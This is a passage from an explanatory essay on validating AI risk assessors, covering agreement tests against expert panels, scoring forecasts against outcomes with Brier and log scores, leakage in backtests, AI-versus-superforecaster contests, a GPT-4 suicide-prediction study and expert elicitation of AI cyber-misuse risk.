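Using alpha fixes the alt-test's problem with rare cases. If three experts agree perfectly on which 2% of patients are high-risk, replacing one of them with a program that always answers "low" reduces alpha from 1 to 0.49, so the program fails.

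Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 AIs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, which told the AI to reason step by step, the AI passed in 71 of 201 combinations of AI and dataset (35%). With the best prompt for each combination, it passed in 95 (47%). The second figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best prompts using the same cases they used for the test.

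Whether an AI passed depended mostly on the task. Every AI passed at predicting the star ratings of restaurant reviews. None passed at rating how lonely a person seemed from a text, even though the human raters agreed very closely with each other (0.90). The best panel that mixed people with an AI reached only 0.61, which implies an agreement of roughly 0.47 between that AI and a person. An AI's success on one kind of judgment is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

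One of the image datasets had known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the test selects accurate AIs. Nine combinations of AI and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but the task was naming everyday objects, which people get right 94% of the time.

About 100 cases were often enough. In simulations with 100 cases, the test passed 88% of AIs that were better than the human raters and fewer than 5% of those that were worse. The worse AIs were considerably worse, so the test would probably pass more of those that are only slightly worse, which the margin is designed to allow. The AIs that passed on the real datasets with 300 cases typically needed 111. These figures don't apply to rare harms, because 100 random cases would include very few high-risk ones.

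### Whether a weaker panel should set an easier bar

The AltRA-Test's margin grows as the experts agree less, whereas Calderon and colleagues advise a smaller allowance for their test, below 0.1, when agreement is low.

Omar and colleagues argue that some tasks are harder or more subjective, so agreement varies more and the test should allow a larger loss of agreement. A fixed margin of 0.04 would also allow disagreement to double among experts whose alpha is 0.96, but to rise only slightly among experts whose alpha is 0.30.

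However, experts may also disagree because the rubric is vague or because the developer recruited poor raters. Either problem makes the test easier to pass, because the AI has less agreement to match and is allowed to fall further short of it. In the last row of the table, an AI could pass while agreeing with the experts less than half as well as they agree with one another. If human agreement is 0.10, an AI that answers at random lowers the agreement of a three-person panel by about 0.07, which is less than the margin of 0.09. In the simulations, random AIs started to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

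That minimum keeps out random answers but is too low for most risk assessment. If experts agree this little, the evaluator should first find out why, as Jafari and colleagues did by interviewing their psychiatrists. If the task is hard even for the best available experts, a proportional margin is defensible. But the evaluator should still set a fixed limit based on how much harm errors would do, and apply whichever of the two is stricter. Publishing how well the experts agreed with each other next to the verdict also shows when an AI has passed by matching a poor panel.

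A low alpha can also occur when experts hold different but consistent views. An AI may then pass by agreeing with the largest group. Omar and colleagues examined this using safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Four AIs passed when all the raters were pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latino raters. An evaluator could likewise test agreement with psychiatrists and crisis counsellors separately, as long as each group supplies at least three ratings per case.

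### A second panel as the benchmark

When the reference standard comes from a panel that discusses each case, the natural human benchmark is another panel. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) used one at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of two specialists reviewed 300 patients' records and agreed on a diagnosis for each. They also scored one AI-written diagnosis per patient from 1 to 5 on accuracy, alternative diagnoses considered, reasoning and patient safety. The researchers wanted a jury of three AI models to score thousands of other diagnoses, so they needed to know whether the jury scored like a human panel.

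A second human panel scored 30 of the same AI-written diagnoses. The table shows how closely the jury and the second panel each matched the original panels.

| | Correlation: AI jury | Correlation: second panel | Weighted kappa: AI jury | Weighted kappa: second panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Alternative diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
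| Safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

This design is much fairer than comparing the jury with a consensus and the specialists with each other, because the jury and the second panel were compared with the same target. The jury did better on every measure, but by kappa its lead on diagnosis and safety was very small. The jury's scores averaged about one point lower than the panels', which reduces kappa but not correlation.

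The comparison is also uncertain because the jury's figures come from 300 cases and the second panel's from only 30. For diagnosis, the 95% interval for the correlation is roughly 0.61 to 0.74 for the jury and 0.05 to 0.66 for the second panel, so the two may be closer than they appear. Calculating the jury's agreement on the same 30 cases would at least remove differences in case difficulty.

The second panel also saw no patient records, only the original panel's diagnosis and reasoning and the AI's answer, whereas the original specialists had read the whole record before scoring. The researchers did this to match the jury's conditions, which makes comparing the jury with the second panel fairer. But two panels that had both read the records would probably have agreed more, and their level of agreement is the right benchmark for deciding whether the jury could replace the original panels.

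The jury's strictness is easier to fix. Bassett and colleagues used the specialists' scores to convert the jury's scores to the human scale. This removes the average gap but not the jury's errors about individual patients.

### What a pass leaves out

An AI can pass the test and still make rare, severe errors. If it makes no dangerous mistake in 100 cases, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 300 patients in 10,000. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without one. Average scores can hide these errors too. All ten AIs that Bassett and colleagues tested had better average safety scores than the hospital's routine diagnoses, but the researchers are still concerned about the AIs' most dangerous recommendations. An evaluator should therefore set a separate limit for severe errors, test the AI against it on a sample with many high-risk cases, and read each severe error.

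Passing the test doesn't show that the AI is accurate, either. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors the AI shares with the human raters.

Developers may also use a pass on either test to justify replacing a whole panel of experts with the AI, but neither test supports that. The AltRA-Test replaces one rating in a panel of three, and the alt-test compares the AI with one expert at a time. If a single expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.60, the average of three experts' ratings has a reliability of 0.82 by the Spearman-Brown formula, while an AI as reliable as one expert has only 0.60. Averaging three runs of the AI wouldn't make up the difference, because its runs tend to repeat the same mistakes.

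### When to test again

Changing the prompt can reverse the result. When Calderon and colleagues added four worked examples to the prompt for the emotional-support dataset, Gemini 1.5 Flash's average winning rate rose from 0.02 to 0.61, but GPT-4o's fell from 0.55 to 0.03. Newer models are also sensitive to prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the AltRA-Test on 16 of 20 datasets with examples in its prompt, and on 12 with instructions to reason step by step.

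A developer should repeat the test after changing the model, the prompt, the rubric or parameters such as temperature, and before using the AI with a new kind of patient or in a new language. When testing in several settings, the evaluator should correct for multiple comparisons and report how many settings the AI passed in. If the supplier can update the model without notice, the developer needs a fixed version, or at least regular checks on cases with known expert ratings.

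To avoid collecting new expert ratings for every version, the developer can keep a private set of expert-rated cases and run each new version on it, replacing the cases once anyone has used the results to improve the prompt. For a small change, such as rewording one sentence of the prompt, the developer can first run the old and new versions on several thousand unrated cases. If a noticeable number of ratings change, or any change from high-risk to low-risk, the new version needs a full test.

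Developers also have to compare each version with the experts again, not just with the previous version. If they allow a loss of 5 percentage points at every update and compare only with the previous version, four updates could leave the AI 20 points worse than the version that passed.

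## Checking experts and AI against what happened

Experts can be wrong, so where records show what happened, an evaluator should score the AI and the experts on the same cases against those outcomes. Without the experts' scores, the evaluator can't tell whether an AI that identifies 60% of the patients who later deteriorate did poorly on easy cases or better than any physician could. Scoring both also shows who was right when they disagreed, which measures of agreement can't show.

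### The Brier score and calibration

The most common score for probabilities is the *Brier score*. For each case, the evaluator records the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts this from the stated probability and squares the difference. The Brier score is the average of these squares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

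Suppose an expert and an AI both put the risk of harm at 30% for each of 1,000 patients, and 100 of the patients (10%) are harmed. The squared error is (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49, for each patient who is harmed and 0.3², or 0.09, for each of the others. The average is 0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.09, or 0.13. The expert and the AI agree perfectly, but someone who knew only the base rate and said 10% for everyone would have scored better, at 0.09.

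| Forecasts for the 1,000 patients | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 30% for everyone | 0.13 |
| 0% for everyone | 0.10 |
| 10% for everyone | 0.09 |
| 30% for 200 patients, of whom 60 come to harm, and 5% for the other 800, of whom 40 do | 0.08 |

The forecasts in the last two rows are both perfectly calibrated, since the stated risks match how often harm occurs. But saying 10% for everyone doesn't help a nurse decide whom to call first, so a good forecast needs more than calibration.

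To check calibration, the evaluator groups cases with similar forecasts and compares the average forecast in each group with the share of cases where the event happened. The groups have to be large, because small ones leave too much uncertainty about the true rate. If 60 of 200 patients come to harm, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 24% to 37%. If 6 of 20 do, it runs from 15% to 52%, which is consistent with forecasts as different as 20% and 50%.

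The Brier score is a weak check when harm is rare. In the table, ruling out harm for everyone scores almost as well as stating the base rate. If only one patient in 1,000 came to harm, the two scores would be 0.001 and 0.000999. A *logarithmic score*, which uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible if it then happens. With either score, a validation report should include the result of always stating the base rate and show separately how the AI did on the cases that ended in harm.

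Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected Brier score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. The average absolute difference between forecast and outcome isn't a proper score. A forecaster who believes the risk is 30% can expect an average difference of 0.42 by saying 30%, and a better score of 0.30 by saying 0%.

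### Keeping the answers out of the test

Forecasting tournaments have rules that also suit tests of risk assessment. The organiser writes each question before anyone knows the answer and specifies how to settle it, such as "Will this patient visit an emergency department for self-harm within 90 days, according to the hospital's records?" The people and the AI then forecast at about the same time, without seeing each other's answers.

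Waiting for outcomes takes time, so developers often *backtest* an AI by asking it about past events as if they hadn't happened yet. As with published case studies, the AI may recall the answers from its training data. Evaluators can detect this by comparing its forecasts on questions settled before and after its training ended, if they adjust for differences in difficulty. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) makes this adjustment with a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the model, such as crowd forecasts made at the time.

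Restricting an AI's web searches to pages from before a certain date won't reliably keep the answers from it, because a page with an old date may contain newer content. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that this substantially inflates measured accuracy. The choice of search results can also give a clue. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned an article about how the Electoral College works, which is relevant to the search only because of what happened on January 6, 2021.

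Even the choice of questions can reveal outcomes. After a company shuts down, journalists write less about it, so someone who writes questions from later news will rarely ask about that company. An AI can then do well by assuming that any company it is asked about survived. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends using only questions where the evaluator could have confirmed every possible answer. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it tested an AI on the old records of its current patients, since none of them has died. It should instead sample from everyone who was a patient on the forecast date.

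### AI against the best human forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus holds regular contests between AI forecasting programs, or bots, and professional forecasters it chooses for their track records. In the spring 2026 contest, the professionals and the bots both forecast 99 questions on subjects such as petrol prices and company filings. The professionals had three days per question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered during the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus made a team forecast by combining the forecasts of the ten bots that did best on other questions, so luck on the 99 didn't help a bot get onto the team.

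*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat the ten-bot team by 0.26 points per question in the summer contest. The score for a yes/no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A gap of 0.26 points therefore means that the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability about 0.3% lower than the professionals did, e.g. 59.8% instead of 60%. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20.03 points, or a probability about 18% lower.

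The difference in summer 2026 was far from significant (*p* = 0.935). The *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 points on either side of the observed difference. The bots would therefore pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 10 points and fail one with a margin of 5.

The result also applies to a team of selected bots. When Wilson ranked bots and professionals individually, four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. A customer who buys a single forecasting program shouldn't expect it to do as well as the top ten combined.

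ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of predicting geopolitical events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The *p*-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for submissions by xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

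The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so they never saw most of the questions the AI systems answered, and the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable because matching superforecasters who work alone is easier than matching them at their usual work. The company's other argument, that Metaculus's professionals have won every contest by a large margin, doesn't fit the 2026 results.

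Another problem is that half of ForecastBench's questions come from forecasting platforms, and forecasters could see the platform's current estimate, or "market price", before answering. Someone could do fairly well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, calculates how well. ForecastBench converts its difficulty-adjusted Brier scores into an index, 100 × (1 − √score). Epoch AI explains that 100% on this index is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

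| Forecaster, on market questions | Index in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Anyone who submits the price they were shown | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, not shown the price | 51.5 |

Copying the price gets a forecaster about four fifths of the way from the score of an uninformed guess to that of the superforecasters. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters each beat the price (*p* = 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus cautions that you can't tell how a forecaster made a forecast from its closeness to the price, partly because outside developers don't publish what information their systems were given.

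The same thing can happen in a hospital. If the AI's input includes the triage nurse's rating, the AI can predict outcomes about as well as the nurse by repeating it. An evaluator should therefore calculate the score from copying the nurse's rating and credit the AI only with any improvement over that score.

Scores from different dates may not be comparable either. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The index depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions, and the pool had become harder.

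### When the experts lean the same way

Outcomes can also show that a whole group of experts is wrong in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts about AI with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public greatly underestimated that progress. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

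Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI reached 53% a year before that date. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

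An AI assessor that reproduced the superforecasters' estimates would have passed a test of agreement with them and made the same mistakes. A larger panel would have erred in the same direction.

These misses are less independent than they look, because nearly all the questions depend on how fast AI improves. One unexpectedly fast trend could explain most of them. Todd attributes many of the misses in his early forecasts to doubt about whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP and employment by now. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that experts tended to underestimate AI capabilities in this period, but weaker evidence that they always will.

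An evaluator can check whether forecasts are consistently too high or too low by subtracting the outcome rate from the average forecast, separately for each subject. If experts put the average risk of violent reoffending at 30% and it occurred in 15% of cases, they overestimated the risk, and an AI that agrees with them will overestimate it too.

### Clinicians, GPT-4 and later suicide plans

*Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction* (Lee, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) scored both clinicians and an AI against later events. It used records from Brightside, a US online mental health service. When patients joined, they described what they were feeling in their own words. Every two weeks, Brightside asked them to complete a questionnaire that included questions about suicidal thoughts and specific plans.

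Three psychiatrists and three psychologists, with 10 to 30 years of experience, read the opening descriptions without knowing what happened later. They predicted whether each patient would report suicidal thoughts with a plan, first from the description alone and then also knowing whether the patient had ever attempted suicide. GPT-4, now an old model, did the same. This table covers the predictions made with knowledge of previous attempts, for the 120 patients who first reported a plan after joining, on average about two months later, and 200 who never reported suicidal thoughts.

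| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six clinicians, average | 71% | 46% | 86% | 69% |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 74% | 51% | 48% |
| Previous attempt means "yes" | 71% | 33% | 93% | 74% |
| "No" for everyone | 62.5% | 0% | 100% | n/a |

On average, the clinicians were no more accurate than a rule based only on previous suicide attempts, though they found more of the patients who went on to report a plan. GPT-4 found the most of these patients, but it also flagged about half of those who never reported suicidal thoughts. Whether finding the extra patients is worth the false alarms depends on what happens after a patient is flagged.

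An agreement study would have missed most of this. The average kappa between GPT-4 and a clinician was 0.33, which doesn't show that the clinicians missed more than half of the patients or that GPT-4 raised so many false alarms. Agreement among the clinicians didn't guarantee accuracy either. Working from the descriptions alone, all six gave the same answer for 48 of the 120 patients who later reported a plan, and they were wrong about 36 of those 48. An AI that gave the same answers as the clinicians whenever they were unanimous would have missed the same 36 patients.

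The counts also suggest a fault in GPT-4's reasoning. When the researchers added either "I have attempted suicide before" or "I have never attempted suicide before" to each description, its false alarms rose from 59 to 98. Only 14 of the 200 patients without suicidal thoughts had ever made an attempt, so at least 25 of the 39 additional false alarms must have involved patients who said they never had. GPT-4 may have been reacting to the mention of suicide regardless of whether the patient had attempted it.

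The study is limited as evidence about predicting suicide. It measured reported plans, so a patient who hid a plan or stopped answering the questionnaire could count as low-risk. It left out patients who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, who are probably the hardest to classify. Patients who later reported a plan made up 37.5% of the cases in the table, far more than in ordinary practice. If 2% of patients later reported a plan, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the positive predictive value would be about 6% for the clinicians, 3% for GPT-4 and 9% for the rule about previous attempts.

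Lee and colleagues also report that GPT-4 was 89% accurate on cases where all six clinicians had predicted the outcome correctly. This figure is of limited use to a clinic, which can't know in advance which unanimous predictions will be correct.

Newer models would probably give different results, but the design is worth repeating, especially the comparison with a simple rule. A new version could ask for probabilities instead of yes/no answers, so that the evaluator could check calibration, and could include every patient who joined in a given period.

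### When a warning changes the outcome

Effective treatment can make an accurate risk estimate look too high. Suppose an AI gives 100 patients a 40% risk of attempting suicide, and 40 of them would make an attempt without treatment. Their clinicians see the warnings and offer treatment that halves the risk, so 20 make an attempt. The AI now appears to have overstated the risk by a factor of two, and its Brier score of 0.20 is worse than the 0.16 that an estimate of 20% would have received. If the developer retrains the AI on these outcomes, it may give similar patients lower risk estimates, and those patients may not get the treatment that protected this group.

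Running the AI silently, so that nobody sees its ratings, prevents it from influencing the outcome. But clinicians still treat the patients they are worried about, which can distort a comparison between them and the AI. Suppose a clinician correctly identifies ten patients who would attempt suicide without treatment, and an AI correctly identifies ten others. The clinician treats the ten they identified and prevents five attempts, while nobody acts on the AI's warnings. The records then show ten correct warnings by the AI and only five by the clinician, although they were equally good at identifying patients at risk.

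The experts who made predictions in the Brightside study didn't treat the patients, which avoids part of this problem. But those patients were all receiving some form of care, so the study measured how well people and GPT-4 predicted what happens to patients in treatment. The evaluator should state this condition in the claim, for example as "risk of a suicide attempt within 90 days under the clinic's usual care". Analysts can also use records of who received which treatment to estimate the risk without treatment, but they have to assume that the records capture why some patients were treated and others weren't.

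Silent testing also has an ethical limit. If the AI flags someone in immediate danger, the people running the test need a plan for intervening, and they should decide beforehand how to count such cases.

### What a trial of decisions adds

An agreement study tests whether an AI gives the ratings that experts would give, while a randomised trial of decision support tests whether patients do better when clinicians have the AI's ratings. An AI can agree with experts and still make no difference to patients, perhaps because nurses ignore its warnings or because it flags only people they already knew were in danger. An AI that agrees only moderately with experts could still help a clinic where no expert would otherwise have looked at the patient.

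A trial can only support conclusions about what it measures. For example, the heart ultrasound trial by He and colleagues showed that cardiologists changed measurements made by the AI less often than those made by sonographers. It did not show whether patients lived longer or received better treatment, which would have required following them up.

Trials that measure harm directly have to be large when the harm is rare. Suppose 2% of a service's patients attempt suicide within a year and the developer hopes the AI will reduce this to 1.5%. The trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. It would need more if the researchers randomised whole clinics, which they might prefer because a clinician who sees the AI's ratings for some patients may start to assess the others differently.

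A smaller trial could measure whether more of the right patients receive a follow-up call, but someone has to decide who the right patients are, which usually means going back to expert judgment. If the follow-up calls are ineffective, even perfect risk assessments won't reduce the number of attempts, so a trial that finds no reduction doesn't prove that the AI rated patients badly.

### When expert agreement is the better standard

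Despite their weaknesses, expert judgments are sometimes a better reference standard than outcomes, which can be too rare, too slow to appear, or impossible to observe. If a harm affects one person in 10,000 each year, an evaluator would have to follow 200,000 people for a year to see about 20 cases, and the confidence interval for sensitivity would still be wide. By the time a five-year study of reoffending ends, the developer will probably have replaced the model several times.

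Agreement with experts is also a better test than outcomes when people nearly always respond to the danger. If a caller says they have just taken an overdose, an ambulance will go out whatever the AI's rating, and most such callers may survive. An AI that rated these calls low-risk could therefore look well calibrated against survival. It is much better to compare its ratings with those of emergency physicians, who would rate the danger before anyone intervened.

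Evaluators can strengthen an expert standard by testing the experts on related questions whose answers are soon known and reliably recorded. A panel that rates suicide risk could also forecast which patients will miss their next appointment or go to an emergency department within a month. Poor calibration on those questions would be a reason for caution about the panel's other ratings. Good calibration is less informative, because skill may not carry over to other questions. Superforecasters, for example, earned their reputation by predicting geopolitical events but badly underestimated AI progress.

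## Validating estimates of risks that cannot be observed

Evaluators can't check every risk assessment against outcomes, because some are about situations that may never arise. Suppose a company wants to know how likely a criminal gang would be to succeed in a cyberattack with help from an AI model the company hasn't released. That probability is a *conditional quantity*, meaning one that depends on stated assumptions, in this case about the gang, its target and the model's abilities.

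A single event can't show whether such an estimate is accurate. Suppose experts give a gang using an AI model a 40% chance of carrying out a successful attack, and an AI assessor gives it 60%. If the company releases the model and a gang's attack succeeds, that result is only 1.5 times as likely under the AI's estimate as under the experts'. Even six successes in ten attacks would give a 95% interval of 31% to 83%, which includes both estimates. The ten attacks would also have to involve similar gangs, targets and AI models, and the targets' defences might improve between attacks. Victims often don't disclose attacks, and attackers rarely publicise their failures. If the company never releases the model, there will be no attacks to count.

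The model's *uplift*, meaning how much it raises the gang's chance of success, is even harder to observe, because the same attack can't happen both with the model's help and without it.

Murray and colleagues use expert panels to estimate cyber risk. They calculate the expected yearly harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Errors multiply too, so a panel that estimates all four at half their true values will put the total at a sixteenth of its true value.

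### Human and simulated experts on the same questions

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to nine kinds of attack. For one of them, ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts estimated ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability. They followed the IDEA protocol, with two rounds of estimates.

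The researchers put the same questions to five AI-simulated experts. They created these by prompting a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with *personas*, descriptions of security specialists with different backgrounds. They ran only one round of questions because a second round in early trials hadn't noticeably improved the estimates.

The AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the humans'. The human experts also disagreed most with one another about these quantities. With all the factors combined, the humans' estimate of how much AI increases total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

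The simulated experts were also less uncertain, which can lower an estimate of total risk even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities, the study fits a curve to each expert's answers, with a mean of (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the lowest loss is $5 million and the most likely is $10 million, the mean is about $24 million when the highest is $100 million, but $12.5 million when the highest is $30 million. In two of the other scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that current AI makes attacks *less* harmful overall. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to ranges that were too narrow and too symmetric, and partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder attackers.

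The human experts became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense for systems that nobody had yet seen. The simulated experts' uncertainty showed no clear pattern, and they sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI, although they had been told that it could do everything the less capable one could.

An evaluator can look for contradictions like this without outcomes or expert ratings. In this case, the AI may have been reacting to how relevant each example task seemed, or the researchers may have misranked the tasks by difficulty. The human experts also saw all the tasks at once, which would have helped them to be consistent, but they still made mistakes. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline (the estimate for attackers without AI), and another gave the same answer at every level of capability.

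Only the ransomware scenario has human estimates. The results for the other eight come from simulated experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. Close agreement on probabilities in one scenario only weakly supports the results for the other eight, and the disagreement about quantities is a reason to distrust their totals. Murray and colleagues call the comparison tentatively promising and advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

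### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, propose a way to test AI panels on questions that have no observable answer. Their panels imitate the Delphi method as follows:

1. Five personas on the same model receive the question and the evidence. Each gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons without seeing the others' answers.
2. An AI mediator summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without naming anyone or recommending a number.
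3. Each persona reads the summary, then confirms or revises its estimate.
4. The researchers combine the final estimates, usually by taking the mean or median.

A three-round human Delphi study typically takes three to four months. A panel using GPT-5.1 repeated the ransomware study in 11 minutes for about $11.

Lorenz and Fritz set two *necessary conditions* for a reliable estimator. It must be accurate and well calibrated on *proxies*, which are similar questions whose answers can be checked, and its estimates must respond appropriately to evidence. Agreement with human experts and written reasoning that addresses the substance of the question can add support. Disagreement with experts doesn't automatically disqualify an AI panel, because the experts may be wrong.

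The proxies came from three public benchmarks that measure how often AI agents complete cybersecurity tasks. The researchers hid one agent's success rate, showed the panel the other agents' results and asked it to estimate the hidden rate. The table gives the results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the two leading models in the study, both since superseded.

| Benchmark | Hidden figures | Correlation with the true figures | Average error (percentage points) | Average error from guessing the other agents' mean |
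|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 30 | 0.95–0.97 | 5.7–6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 20 | 0.97–0.98 | 4.5–4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 23 | 0.91–0.93 | 4.9–5.6 | 16.7 |

The panels clearly did better than the simple rule, probably not because the models remembered published results. When asked to recall Cybench scores without seeing any other results, the models made errors about three to four times as large. Accuracy was also similar for agents whose scores appeared after the models' training data ended.

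The correlation for BountyBench is less impressive than it looks. The benchmark has three types of task, and agents find it much easier to fix a security flaw than to discover one. Using only the average for each type as the estimate for every task of that type gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71.

The personas' plausible ranges contained the true figure in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz say that readers shouldn't treat these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. That is fair, but it leaves a gap in the validation, because a risk model needs estimates of how wrong its inputs might be. An AI panel whose best guesses are accurate enough may still be unfit to supply those ranges.

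To test whether the estimates responded to evidence, the researchers repeated the task with the names and descriptions of the agents, the benchmark or both removed. The correlation was −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym with both removed, compared with 0.97 and 0.92 with both included. On BountyBench, the within-type correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.71.

A panel can produce negative figures simply by averaging the scores it can see. Suppose three agents score 10%, 20% and 60%, and a panel with no information about them guesses each agent's score by averaging the other two. It will guess 40% for the weakest agent and 15% for the strongest, so its guesses fall as the true scores rise. The panels did improve from this starting point, but nearly all of the improvement came from revealing the agents' identities, and describing the benchmark made little difference. The test therefore shows mainly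 that the models can identify which AI agents are stronger.

### Whether the proxies resemble the target

A proxy test is informative only if an estimator that is bad at the real task would probably fail it. An AI that compares benchmark scores very well but knows nothing about criminals could pass this one. If it judged an agent to be better than one that scored 20% and worse than one that scored 40%, it could guess 30%. A panel estimating a gang's chance of success can't do the same, because it has no list of similar gangs' results.

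The proxies also involve little extrapolation. On CyberGym, the calibration error was largest for the highest scores, where the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel could see. Assessments of future AI models require the same kind of estimate. The proxy tests also used only one round of answers, so they didn't test the effect of the mediator's summary.

Human experts disagree about whether benchmark results are informative about real attacks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) told experts that a criminal group without AI had a 25% chance of creating and deploying working malware. They then described a puzzle-like security task from Cybench and asked what the chance would be if the group had an AI that could solve that task but nothing harder. The experts worked in two panels and considered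 five tasks, each harder than the last.

Panel A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI that could solve the hardest puzzles would help them a great deal. Panel B replied, in effect, that each puzzle is an isolated problem while real malware development involves many connected ones, and that few people know how to use AI well for that work. Murray and colleagues call the distance between a test result and what it means in the real world the *inference gap*, and argue that adding more puzzles to the benchmark won't close it.

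The inference gap is also the main weakness of the proxy test. Predicting benchmark scores accurately doesn't help decide between Panel A and Panel B, because they agreed on what the AI could do in the benchmark but disagreed about what would follow. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that the gap between benchmarks and real outcomes is structural and that none of their tests is definitive proof. They suggest staged attacks with controlled outcomes, or long-term studies that compare estimates with recorded incidents.

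### Which experts the AI should match

Across the five tasks, the average estimates of the two human panels, A and B, differed by 16.6 percentage points. Lorenz and Fritz gave the same questions to AI panels. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from Panel A by an average of 5.0 points and the Opus 4.1 panel by 12.8, so both were closer to Panel A than Panel B was.

If Panel B is the standard, the result looks much worse. Since the human panels were 16.6 points apart, the GPT-5.1 panel must have differed from Panel B by at least 11.6 points on average. The Opus 4.1 panel's estimates were generally higher than Panel A's, which were higher than Panel B's, so the Opus 4.1 panel probably differed from Panel B by close to 29 points.

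The malware study's published estimates can also be compared with a constant answer. On the first four tasks, answering 25% every time, regardless of the AI's abilities, would have differed from Panel B's estimates by only about 4 points on average, but from Panel A's by about 17. A small difference from Panel B would therefore be poor evidence of good judgment. The GPT-5.1 panel's small difference from Panel A is better evidence, because it shows that the panel shared Panel A's view of how much a capable AI would help.

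Neither human panel is a reliable standard. For the third and fourth tasks, Panel A's figure comes from three people and Panel B's from two. Discussion also widened the gap between the panels on the fourth task from 18 points to 25, as Panel A's average rose from 52% to 58% while Panel B's stayed at about 33%. The same people might have given different estimates if they had been grouped differently.

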